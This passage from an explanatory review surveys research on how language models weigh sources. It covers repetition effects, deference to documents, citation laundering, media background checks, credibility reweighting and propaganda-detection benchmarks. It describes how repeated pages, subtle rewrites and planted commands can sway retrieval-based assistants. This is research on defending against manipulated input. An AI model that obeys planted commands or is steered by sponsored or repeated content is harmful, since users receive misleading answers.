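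All 13 models favoured a table with any named source over one marked as having no source available. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An author's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

The ranking is reasonable for these questions. A civil registry should be more reliable than a random account about someone's nationality. But because neither has a reason to lie about it, the experiment did not test whether models consider a source's motives. A model that ranks government sources first in general would also do so when a ministry reports on its own conduct, a case where a historian would look for another source.

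The ranking was also fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two copies of a table from social media.

- When the copies came from two different users, every model switched to the social media version, and preferences moved by 34 percentage points on average.
- When both copies came from the same user, preferences still moved by 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence at all.
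- When a single table named both users as its sources, preferences moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government.

So the models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of people who agreed. This matters for search because a sponsor can publish the same claim on many pages. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

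When the researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually agreed with the models' behaviour and were more emphatic. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one type of source as more credible and significantly favoured the other when choosing between facts. Asking a model whether it trusts a source is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it will use that source.

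### Documents against users and memory

Even the word "document" can work as a source label. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. They added a sentence attributing an answer to the user, to a document, or to each of them, and varied whether the answer was right. The wording was otherwise the same, so differences in how the models responded to users and documents came from the attribution.

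For each model, Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct statement from a user or a document raised the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference for documents grew with *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama family, the ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after. Qwen3 models favoured documents more strongly when they reasoned before answering.

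Li and colleagues also describe most of the models as impressionable. Models adopted a correct suggestion 78–90% of the time on average when their own answer was wrong, but they kept a correct answer only 31–41% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. They kept it less often when the wrong suggestion came from a document than when it came from a user.

Some of this is understandable, because a bare statement contains nothing to examine and the models usually had to answer with a single letter. But the documents had no author, publisher or date either. Models that defer to a text because it is a document would give the supplement shop's page the same extra trust as the medical review.

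Training on examples with both helpful and misleading statements made two smaller models more selective, but with a drawback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, kept 67% of its correct answers under pressure, up from 18%, while its acceptance of valid corrections fell from 92% to 65%. When Li and colleagues made the statements more natural and specific to the question, the difference between user and document labels almost disappeared. Labels may therefore matter less on real pages, where the text is richer, than in experiments with bare statements.

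An older study, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), shows that labels also affect which documents a model cites. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 sets of search results in which only one document contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model, then swapped the labels without changing the text. Adding authorship labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3–18%. All three models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human, even when a model had written them.

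In one test with human-written answers, 60% of Llama 3's citations were correct when the source labels were true, but only 45% were correct when they were swapped. The share of correct answers barely changed, falling from 79% to 76%. A misleading label can therefore send readers to the wrong source even when the answer is right. These models are several generations old, so the figures may not reflect the size of the problem today.

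### Failing to infer a motive, or failing to use it

A model may trust a paid recommendation too much because it didn't recognise the motive, or because it recognised the motive but ignored it when rating the product. In the first case the model needs better information or training, but in the second it may only need a prompt that makes it take the motive into account.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated the two problems in the case of reliability, which is related to motive but broader. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. They then told the model that a news site had given a certain figure, and measured how far its answer moved. They used 132 news sites with published reliability scores.

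The models changed their answers almost as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at accepting true figures and rejecting false ones, but no better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. GPT-5 had the best score for telling true figures from false ones, but its correlation with reliability was only 0.03.

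Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. How far the answers moved now had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores. Rating the sites first therefore made the models use more of the information they already had about them, but errors in the ratings limited the benefit. A correlation of 1 would be the wrong target, since a model that can already answer correctly should not change its answer for any source.

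A similar gap appears when models judge evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One analyst supported an estimate with impossible statistics. In one case, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when the true margin would be about 1.7.

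When Opus 4.5 reviewed that claim alone, it identified the flaw every time. In the discussion, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. Across three topics, impossible statistics influenced its estimates about as much as valid ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the prompt for the isolated claim asked for a statistical review, though a user who asks about supplements will not ask for one either.

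Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, and concluded that it produced blanket scepticism. Their figures for GPT-5.4 suggest a more selective effect. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, its reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. A specific enough instruction can apparently make at least one recent model use an ability that it otherwise leaves unused.

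The same pattern occurs with advice. The agents in *Under the Influence* could judge the proposed actions correctly, so the paper attributes their susceptibility to bad advisers to misplaced trust. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o handled motives well in the stories and improved on the videos when given one sentence that contained no new information. These results suggest that the models mainly fail to use inferences they are able to make, although their errors about individual news sites show that their judgement is limited too.

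That conclusion applies only to disclosed motives. The stories stated what each speaker would earn, and the video prompts described the text as a sponsor message. The paid blog in the supplement case is harder because the blogger never mentions the brand's payment. A model has to suspect that someone paid for the ranking before it can discount it, and none of these experiments tested whether models would suspect this.

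## Finding out who is behind a document

To discover the payment behind the blog in the supplement case, an assistant has to look outside the text, at who owns the site, how it earns money, what it has published before, and where its claims came from.

Text reveals little even about well-known publishers. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) gave Llama 3.3 articles from 60 websites, all published too recently to be in its training data. Half of the sites were well known, but the model could not identify them from the text. People also have trouble judging sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate the sources of web pages that contradicted each other. The annotators trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media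 Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that reviews news outlets, had flagged as unreliable.

Extra text can even make a model's judgement worse. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five models to rank websites by authority and judged the rankings against PageRank, a score that rises when other important pages link to a site. Qwen3-32B's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank when it saw only the web addresses, and 0.63 when it also saw text from each site. But the text raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 75% on pairs of sites with similar scores.

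### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Address and registration: domain name, age, host, security certificate | Nothing for the name, one lookup for the rest | A privacy service hides the owner |
| The site's own disclosures: "About" page, named authors, sponsorship notices | One or two more pages | An interested party wrote them, or left them out |
| The outlet's record: owners, funding, failed fact-checks, retractions | Several searches and dozens of pages | Nobody has written about the outlet |
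| Who repeats whom: links and shared wording among the retrieved pages | A comparison of all the pages | Sites copy without linking |
| First appearance: the oldest page with the claim, and its evidence | A chain of pages for every claim | The original has disappeared |

A page's web address alone can be useful. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed authority. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly when it used all the pages, and 77% when it first scored the sources by address and kept only the best one. When it kept only the most relevant page, it answered 52% correctly. But PageRank measures prominence, so a respected specialist blog can score below a news aggregator, and a large supplement manufacturer can score above both.

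When a site discloses who runs it, readers can better judge which motive to allow for, but the motive remains. *SourceBench* (2026) scores ownership transparency on a five-point scale, with full marks for a physical address, a phone number and clear leadership. An honest supplement shop would earn all five points and still have a motive to sell supplements.

An assistant can stop checking once it knows enough to answer the question. The Performance Lab blog needs only the first check, because the seller's name is in the web address. The paid ranking might pass all five checks, since a private payment leaves no public trace unless someone reports it. The best clue may be in the blogger's links, if they contain codes that credit the blogger with each sale.

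### Media background checks

Schlichtkrull turned the third check into a task for language models by introducing the *media background check*, a short account of an outlet's ownership, funding, leaning and record. The 2024 dataset contains 6,709 of these checks, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check's reports. Schlichtkrull removed the site's credibility and bias ratings and kept the prose.

In the simplest version of the task, a model writes a check from memory, given only the outlet's name. In the version with retrieval, software runs seven fixed searches and collects up to 30 results for each. A smaller model extracts answers to set questions, such as who owns the outlet, and the language model adds them to its draft one by one. Schlichtkrull excluded Media Bias/Fact Check from the searches so that models could not copy answers from it.

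The main measure, *fact recall*, is the share of facts in the volunteers' check that the generated check also supports. Retrieval raised it from 22.7% to 26.1% for GPT-3.5, and from 24.4% to 25.1% for Llama 3 8B. Because the scoring is noisy, the volunteers' checks score only 84.1% against themselves, but GPT-3.5's score with retrieval was still less than a third of that. It most often missed names, such as the editor's.

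GPT-3.5's answer can differ from the volunteers' without being wrong. The volunteers wrote that advertising funds Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, while GPT-3.5 wrote that the site earns most of its money from supplements and other products. If that is right, a user asking about supplements needs to know it.

Schlichtkrull also tested whether generated checks help people. Eleven researchers answered questions using pairs of web pages that disagreed, with or without checks on the sources. They rated the difficulty of deciding whom to trust at 1.95 with checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The checks did not make answering the questions significantly easier, and Schlichtkrull did not report whether they made answers more accurate. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy with four researchers and 20 claims. It was 49.5% without checks,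 50.3% with the volunteers' checks, and 48.5% when generated checks filled the gaps. The sample is tiny, but these results don't suggest that feeling more certain about a source leads to better answers.

Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions from a single page, with and without a check on the page's source. The same researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without in 26. They also found the answers with checks less misleading. These judgments are opinions, and readers may simply like answers that mention a source's leaning.

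A generated background check also relies on web pages whose authors have their own motives. Checking those authors would require more sources, which would need checking in turn, and so on indefinitely. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that background checks can establish trust only for users who already trust some sources.

### MediaRef and its fixed store of documents

Live searches are expensive, and they make these experiments hard to repeat because rankings change and pages disappear. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) replaces live searches with a fixed store of 21,921 documents about 200 of the outlets. The researchers ran five searches per outlet, added the pages that the volunteers had cited, and removed sites known to quote Media Bias/Fact Check. Every model now draws on the same documents, so changes in Google's results no longer affect the scores.

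The table gives results for five of the eight models. The error rate is the share of facts on which the generated check and the volunteers' check conflict.

| Model | Fact recall from memory | Fact recall with MediaRef | Error rate with MediaRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.4% |
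| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.2% |

The newest of these is a small model from 2025, so the table does not show what today's strongest models can do. Finding the right pages seems to be only part of the problem, since recall stayed below 30% even though the store includes pages that the volunteers used. Some information may be lost when the smaller question-answering model chooses which snippets to pass to the language model.

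GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors, which may matter more than recall if an assistant discounts a source based on the check. But its checks were long, with a median of 458 words, and two of the researchers rated them the least informative among the four models they reviewed.

A fixed store also goes out of date. An outlet can change owners, and an assistant that answers live questions needs current ownership information. MediaRef is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot replace a search.

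### A written check, a score or a block list

Once an assistant has evidence about a source, it can read a written check alongside the document, give the document less weight, or discard it. Ge and colleagues compared versions of all three on 611 claims for which searches had returned conflicting pages. The models had to answer yes or no. The table shows their accuracy when they answered directly, using the volunteers' assessments where available.

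| Use of the assessments | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Written check next to each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| Credibility score added to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Low-credibility sources removed | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |

Written checks did best for all three models, but the gains were small. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the claims, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%. The comparison is more useful for choosing between methods than for judging how well any of them works.

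Giving the model written checks also worked better than removing sources when the checks contained mistakes. When Ge and colleagues used generated checks for outlets that the volunteers had not covered, removing sources cut Llama 3.1's accuracy to 67.1%, while written checks raised it to 75.0%. A model can overrule a doubtful check if the document contains good evidence, but it cannot use a document that has been removed. However, written checks are long, and Ge and colleagues think this is why Qwen 2, which handles long inputs less well, gained the least.

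A score takes up less space but leaves out the reasons for it. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, adding scores to the ranking promoted credible pages that contained less relevant evidence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had more success when they multiplied each document's relevance by a weight for its type of source. Precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But they used only 120 health documents, with labels that identified the weak sources. Search assistants usually lack that information.

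Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, applied the score inside the model instead. As a model writes, components called *attention heads* determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. CrAM first finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. It gives the model a false document, reduces that document's influence in one head at a time, and measures how much the probability of the wrong answer falls. In the heads with the largest effect, it then multiplies the attention to each document by a rescaled credibility score:

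rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With four good documents, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Adding one false document reduced this to 36.8%. Accuracy rose to 49.5% with credibility scores in the prompt, to 57.7% with low-scoring documents removed, and to 62.2% with CrAM.

The formula rescales document scores of 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 to 1, 0.5 and 0, so the selected heads ignore a fairly credible document just because the others are better. If every document is poor, the least bad one keeps its full influence. CrAM also needs access to the model's internal workings, which users of commercial assistants do not have. GPT-3.5 both wrote the false documents and scored credibility from their text, so the experiment did not test evidence about sponsors.

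A block list is the simplest option but loses the most information. It removes a source's accurate reporting along with its propaganda, including misleading claims that the model may need to explain to the user. It also works only if software enforces it. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested the milder approach of listing trusted domains in the prompt of an Icelandic information service. This raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%.

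When the service searched only its own archive of vetted articles, it avoided untrustworthy pages but left many questions unanswered. Reviewers judged that it addressed the question in 48.5% of their evaluations, compared with 91.5% when it searched the web. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers.

The written check preserves the most information about motives because it can include why a source might mislead and on which topics. A block list makes more sense for sites with nothing worth reading, such as pages that exist only to plant commands.

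### Sites without a record

Assistants often use obscure sites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared AI and traditional search engines on almost 56,000 questions. The traditional engines' results did not include 37% of the domains that the AI engines returned.

Background checks on little-known outlets tend to contain little information. Nichols and colleagues reviewed 34 generated checks on local news outlets and scored 71% of them at most one out of three for informativeness. Mistral 7B, for example, wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing fact-checks. The same sentence would fit an honest local paper, a newly launched fake one, or any outlet fact-checkers have never looked at.

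Eldifrawi and colleagues instead judge a site by its articles. Their system checks each article's facts against search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. It then combines the results, giving more weight to recent articles:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

On 300 sites, this weighting raised the accuracy of factual reliability ratings from 90% to 95%. An earlier method that relies more on what models learned about outlets in training was 85% accurate and made most of its errors on the 30 newest sites.

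The weighting has no effect on a site whose articles all date from the same year, because they all count equally. A sponsor could also publish months of accurate articles before a misleading one. A reliability rating does not identify the sponsor, so an assistant that finds no owner, named authors or history should say that it does not know who is behind the page. Automated ratings also have biases, including a tendency to favour left-leaning outlets.

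### Copied claims

Five sites that copied one forum post provide no more evidence than the post itself. Schlichtkrull notes that earlier research on combining sources had already encountered this problem, because a majority vote fails when apparently independent sites copy each other.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models "launder" claims, meaning that they present a claim as established when all the pages supporting it ultimately rely on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Each of the 100 test cases had five pages about an invented fact, such as the founding date of a fictional town. GPT-4o mini laundered the claim in 96% of cases and GPT-4o in 72%, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Those three also accepted 79–96% of similar claims that had independent evidence, so they were not rejecting everything.

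Some of this success came from the wording of the original page, which made its weakness explicit. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only the citations, just three of the twelve models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. Claude Sonnet now laundered most of the claims that shared an origin. Real copied articles rarely state that they started as a guess, so this harder test is probably closer to what models find on the web.

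Showing a model how pages cite each other does not always help either. Jiao and colleagues gave a map of which page cited which to the model that laundered most often, and it still laundered 22 of 30 claims. When they told it that the pages shared one weak origin, it laundered none. The last two checks in the procedure should therefore end with an explicit conclusion, such as "all five pages repeat one anonymous post", instead of a list of links. Reaching that conclusion still depends on finding the links, and a site that paraphrases without citing anyone provides none.

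### State funding and editorial control

A background check that records only government funding would not distinguish Syrian state news from Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV. In a national survey, Icelanders rated RÚV the most politically independent outlet in the country, but a rule against trusting state-funded media would exclude it along with the propaganda.

A good source that is never cited is easy to overlook, because reviewers who flag bad citations have no citation to flag. Einarsson and colleagues found that the Icelandic service never cited RÚV, Iceland's most widely used news source, in 287 web-search answers. RÚV's state funding does not seem to explain the omission, because a slightly different setup with the same model and questions cited RÚV 50 times.

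Better evidence would show who appoints the editors and whether the outlet has published stories that embarrassed its funder. An outlet's reliability can also depend on the topic. Schlichtkrull gives the example of an outlet that readers cannot trust on news about a particular advertiser. A state broadcaster may be reliable on football results but not on its country's army.

An outlet's reputation may also be a poor guide to a particular page. Reviewers flagged eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, and every one they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece submitted by a member of the public. An assistant has to check the byline and section as well as the domain to find the person behind such a page.

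### Pages that no person wrote

A language model may have written the page. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a chatbot's answer comes from "no communicator whose interests could be weighed". The chatbot has no reputation at stake, and its confident tone is not a sign of knowledge. Kubsch concludes that readers have to judge the content instead of the source. Citations help only if someone looks them up, because an invented reference looks like a real one.

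Unlike a chatbot's answer, a machine-written web page exists because somebody chose to publish it. If a supplement company generated the page, the company is the sponsor and its motive is as clear as if an employee had written the text. A site that generates thousands of articles to earn advertising money is a harder case. Its owner profits from each visit whatever the article claims, so a reader who knows the motive still can't predict which way the article is likely to be wrong. The reader can infer only that the owner had little reason to check the article, so the assistant should look for the same claim in a source that had reason to check it.

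### Evidence about the audience

Researchers have done very little work on inferring a document's intended audience from this kind of evidence. Schlichtkrull lists the target audience among the facts a background check can include, and "usual audience" is one of the 42 templates used to score the checks. But none of the six searches that Nichols and colleagues run on their store covers audience, and neither study reports how often models identify the audience correctly.

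Einarsson and colleagues come closest to identifying whom a document was written for, using survey data to describe the politics of each Icelandic outlet's readers. But an outlet's usual readers may differ from the intended audience of a particular article. For instance, a trade magazine read only by pharmacists may carry a sponsored supplement meant for their customers. Surveys of human readers also cannot identify pages that someone wrote for AI systems.

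## Reading aim, technique and audience from the text

When nobody has written about a website, an assistant has only the page to work with. Researchers have spent years building software that finds manipulation in text, mostly in political news. Most of this software detects how an author persuades, because that is easier to label than what the author wants.

### Technique, propaganda and aim

A *persuasion technique* is a recognisable rhetorical device, such as loaded language, name-calling or an appeal to fear. Spotting one means finding particular words in the text. Judging whether a text is propaganda means assessing the whole text, and the result depends on how propaganda is defined. Naming the aim means inferring the author's purpose, which the text may not state. The three tasks can give very different answers, as these invented texts show.

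| Text | Technique | Propaganda? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health ministry poster: "Every cigarette brings your funeral closer" | Appeal to fear | Yes, if one technique is enough | Get people to stop smoking |
| A calm blog ranking in which a brand paid for first place | None | No | Sell one brand |
| An article calling vaccine regulators "murderers" | Name-calling, loaded language | Yes | Destroy trust in the regulator |

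A technique detector would flag the poster and miss the blog, which is the page an assistant should discount. Honest writers use the same techniques as dishonest ones. For example, *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) quotes a standard definition of the technique called doubt, "Questioning the credibility of someone or something", which also describes fact-checking.

### From SemEval to ProBel

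The usual lists of techniques come from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same task. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) trace these lists to a 2019 collection of news articles in which annotators marked 18 techniques. SemEval 2020 merged these into 14 and asked teams to find passages in English news that used them and name the technique in each. Later competitions covered memes in 2021, 23 techniques in news in nine languages in 2023, and memes in four languages in 2024.

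Researchers usually score such systems with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of a system's flags that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to Jose and colleagues, the best system at SemEval 2020 reached 0.62 on techniques.

ProBel is a larger collection of about 48,000 sentences and short passages in Arabic and English, mostly from news. Annotators marked the passages that use any of 23 techniques. Kmainasi and colleagues then tested whether models could detect propaganda and identify which techniques a text used and where. The table shows F1 scores on the English test. The two commercial models worked from instructions alone, while the researchers fine-tuned the two small ones.

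| System | Propaganda or not | Which techniques | Techniques and passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on all tasks | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on each task | 0.73 | 0.39 | Not tested |

The baselines are tossing a coin, always answering with the most common technique, and marking the whole sentence. GPT-5's score of 0.28 is too low for its lists of techniques to be reliable. If its precision and recall were equal, 72% of the techniques it reported would be wrong, and it would miss 72% of those present. In Arabic, always answering with the most common technique scored 0.47, higher than either commercial model.

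Rare techniques are harder still. Eleven of the 23 techniques appeared fewer than 20 times in the English test, and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored zero on ten of them. Human annotators also struggled. Their individual markings had an agreement of only 0.54 with the final English version, where 1 is perfect.

Models detect techniques more accurately when asked for less detail. When Jose and colleagues trained models to find the six most common techniques in news, the average F1 score was 0.30 for exact phrases and 0.82 for whole sentences. An assistant rarely needs the exact boundaries of a loaded phrase, so the sentence-level task is closer to what it has to do.

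ProBel also includes explanations of why each label fits the words, but not why the author wrote them. OpenAI's o1 model wrote these explanations after seeing the correct labels. Kmainasi and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models' explanations by their similarity to o1's. In English, the models scored 0.72, but matching each reference explanation with a random one scored 0.63. The researchers acknowledge that similarity does not show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision.

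### Models as judges of propaganda

In ProBel, a text counts as propaganda if it contains at least one technique, so the smoking poster would qualify. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), a study of posts on a social network for AI agents, also requires that the post's author be deliberately trying to shape perceptions or direct behaviour towards an agenda. Two experts who applied this definition had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini's agreement with each expert was also substantial.

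That is encouraging for a cheap model, but the expert and the model read the same words, so they could agree and still both be wrong about the author's purpose. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout also agreed strongly with people about the techniques in Arabic memes, but their input already included a label for whether the meme was propaganda and an explanation of that label.

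Very high scores for whole articles need similar care. A classifier that Jose and colleagues trained to separate propaganda from other news scored 0.98. Of its 485 propaganda articles, 350 came from one existing collection, while 346 of the 359 non-propaganda articles came from another. A program that identified only each article's collection would score about 0.83 on the full set, so part of the 0.98 may reflect differences between the collections.

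Models without special training tend to label too much text as propaganda. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this, along with a sensitivity to loaded language and name-calling. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason. In tests on tweets about the war in Ukraine, four models often mistook neutral reports and critical comments for propaganda when the tweets combined words about the war with words such as "Nazi". Fine-tuning on 210 tweets greatly reduced these errors. Without it, a model might discard a news report about propaganda because the report quotes propaganda.

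Antelmi and colleagues also asked six small models how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war, on a scale from 1 to 5. When playing a typical social media user, the models gave average ratings of 2.9 to tweets without persuasion techniques and 2.1 to tweets with them. The difference disappeared when the models played a right-leaning user, so they were probably responding to the politics of the tweets at least as much as to the techniques.

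### Machine-written persuasion

A sponsor can now ask a language model to remove the obvious signs of persuasion from a text. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested how this affects detection with a benchmark called Persuaficial. They collected persuasive texts written by people from news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit debating forum. Four language models then paraphrased each text, made its persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages.

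Four models then tried to tell persuasive texts from ordinary ones. The table gives F1 scores for the English news texts.

| Detector | Human original | Subtler rewrite | Stronger rewrite | New text from summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

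Machine-written persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion when the models had strengthened an existing text or written a new one. Paraphrases were about as hard to detect as the human originals, and subtler rewrites were much harder. Subtle rewriting lowered F1 scores by about 20% on average across all the English texts. The other five languages showed the same pattern.

These scores are worse than they look, because half of the texts in each test were persuasive. A program that flagged every text as persuasive would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. All four models scored below 0.67 on the subtle news texts, and none scored meaningfully above it on the human posts from the debating forum. GPT-4.1 Mini's score of 0.40 means it missed at least about half of the subtle texts.

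Modzelewski and colleagues had two trained annotators check 400 of the generated texts, and both agreed that the persuasion was as requested in nearly 98% of cases, so the rewrites had not simply become neutral. The subtle rewrites used "might" more often and had more plain statements and fewer exclamations and rhetorical questions. A supplement seller could make the same change by replacing "This will transform your life!" with "Some users might notice more energy". That would leave a technique detector with less to find, even though the seller's aim was the same.

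### Why people disagree about aims

Stähelin and colleagues compared labels for aims with labels for techniques. Five annotators first described the purpose of 300 tweets in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 17 labels under five broad aims, such as "Shift Blame and Justify Aggression" and "Confuse and Distract". When annotators applied the 17 labels to propaganda tweets, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.31, compared with 0.59 for an existing list of techniques.

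The researchers attribute the annotators' disagreement more to the material than to the instructions, because several aims were often plausible for the same tweet. For one tweet, three annotators chose delegitimising an opponent, two chose shifting blame and two chose distorting reality. All three answers could be right, since an author can pursue one aim through another.

Models learned the broad aims about as well as the broad groups of techniques. After fine-tuning, the best model had a *weighted F1* (an average that counts common labels more) of 0.69 on aims and 0.66 on techniques. Half of the test tweets were not propaganda, so a program that always answered "not propaganda" would have scored 0.33. The test had only 200 tweets, so the small difference between aims and techniques may be noise.

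### The MALINT dataset

MALINT is the largest test of whether models can name aims in English news. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) built it with professional fact-checkers and present it in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*. It contains 1,600 articles from about 50 sources, averaging 963 words, on topics including migration, vaccines, climate change, the European Union and the war in Ukraine.

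Two annotators read each article independently, without seeing the team's rating of its source. They first decided whether the article was credible or disinformation. If they judged it credible, they stopped. If they judged it disinformation, they chose any number of five malicious aims:

- undermining the credibility of public institutions
- changing political views
- undermining international organisations and alliances
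- promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms
- promoting anti-scientific views

The annotators agreed on 85% of the decisions about credibility but only 65% of those about aims. They then discussed their differences, with help from a senior fact-checker where necessary, and agreement between supervisors rose above 95%. The team could therefore reach a consensus, but an outsider reading the same article might not reach the same one.

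The final dataset has 584 articles labelled as disinformation. About two thirds of them have more than one aim. The most common pair, found in 127 articles, is undermining public institutions and undermining international organisations.

### One article, five labels

Suppose an article has the headline "They knew the flu jab was killing pensioners". It falsely claims that the health ministry hid 400 deaths, that the European Union forced the country to buy the vaccine, and that doctors exaggerate flu to make money. It calls the government "traitors" and says that asylum seekers got hospital beds while pensioners died. The last paragraph sells immune-boosting capsules for €39. An annotator could apply the MALINT guidelines to this invented article as follows.

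| Aim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | Yes | The article accuses the ministry of a cover-up |
| Undermining international organisations | Yes | It presents the EU as imposing its will on a member state |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | Yes | It says that medicine exists to make money |
| Changing political views | Unclear | It calls politicians traitors but supports no rival |
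| Promoting social antagonisms | Unclear | It sets pensioners against asylum seekers, in one sentence |

Two careful annotators could easily agree on the first three labels and disagree on the last two. A longer passage about asylum seekers would settle one of those two labels, but the guidelines give no minimum length.

None of the five labels specifically identifies the sale of the capsules. The guidelines mention selling false remedies as one reason to promote anti-scientific views, so that label includes the sale without showing it. A model could name all three clear aims correctly and still miss that the author sells a rival product, which is probably what a user who asked about flu would most want to know.

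### What the MALINT scores measure

Modzelewski and colleagues tested 12 models on 500 of the articles. They fine-tuned seven small models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, on MALINT, and gave five large models instructions but no examples. When each model had to assign all five labels at once, the best small model, RoBERTa Base, had a weighted F1 of 0.82. The best large model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.57, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.50.

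This does not show that small models understand aims better, because fine-tuning gave them hundreds of examples of the annotators' decisions, while the large models were given only the names of the five aims. The large models were also instructed to answer "No" unless they were fully sure, which makes them miss more cases. The researchers chose affordable large models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest ones.

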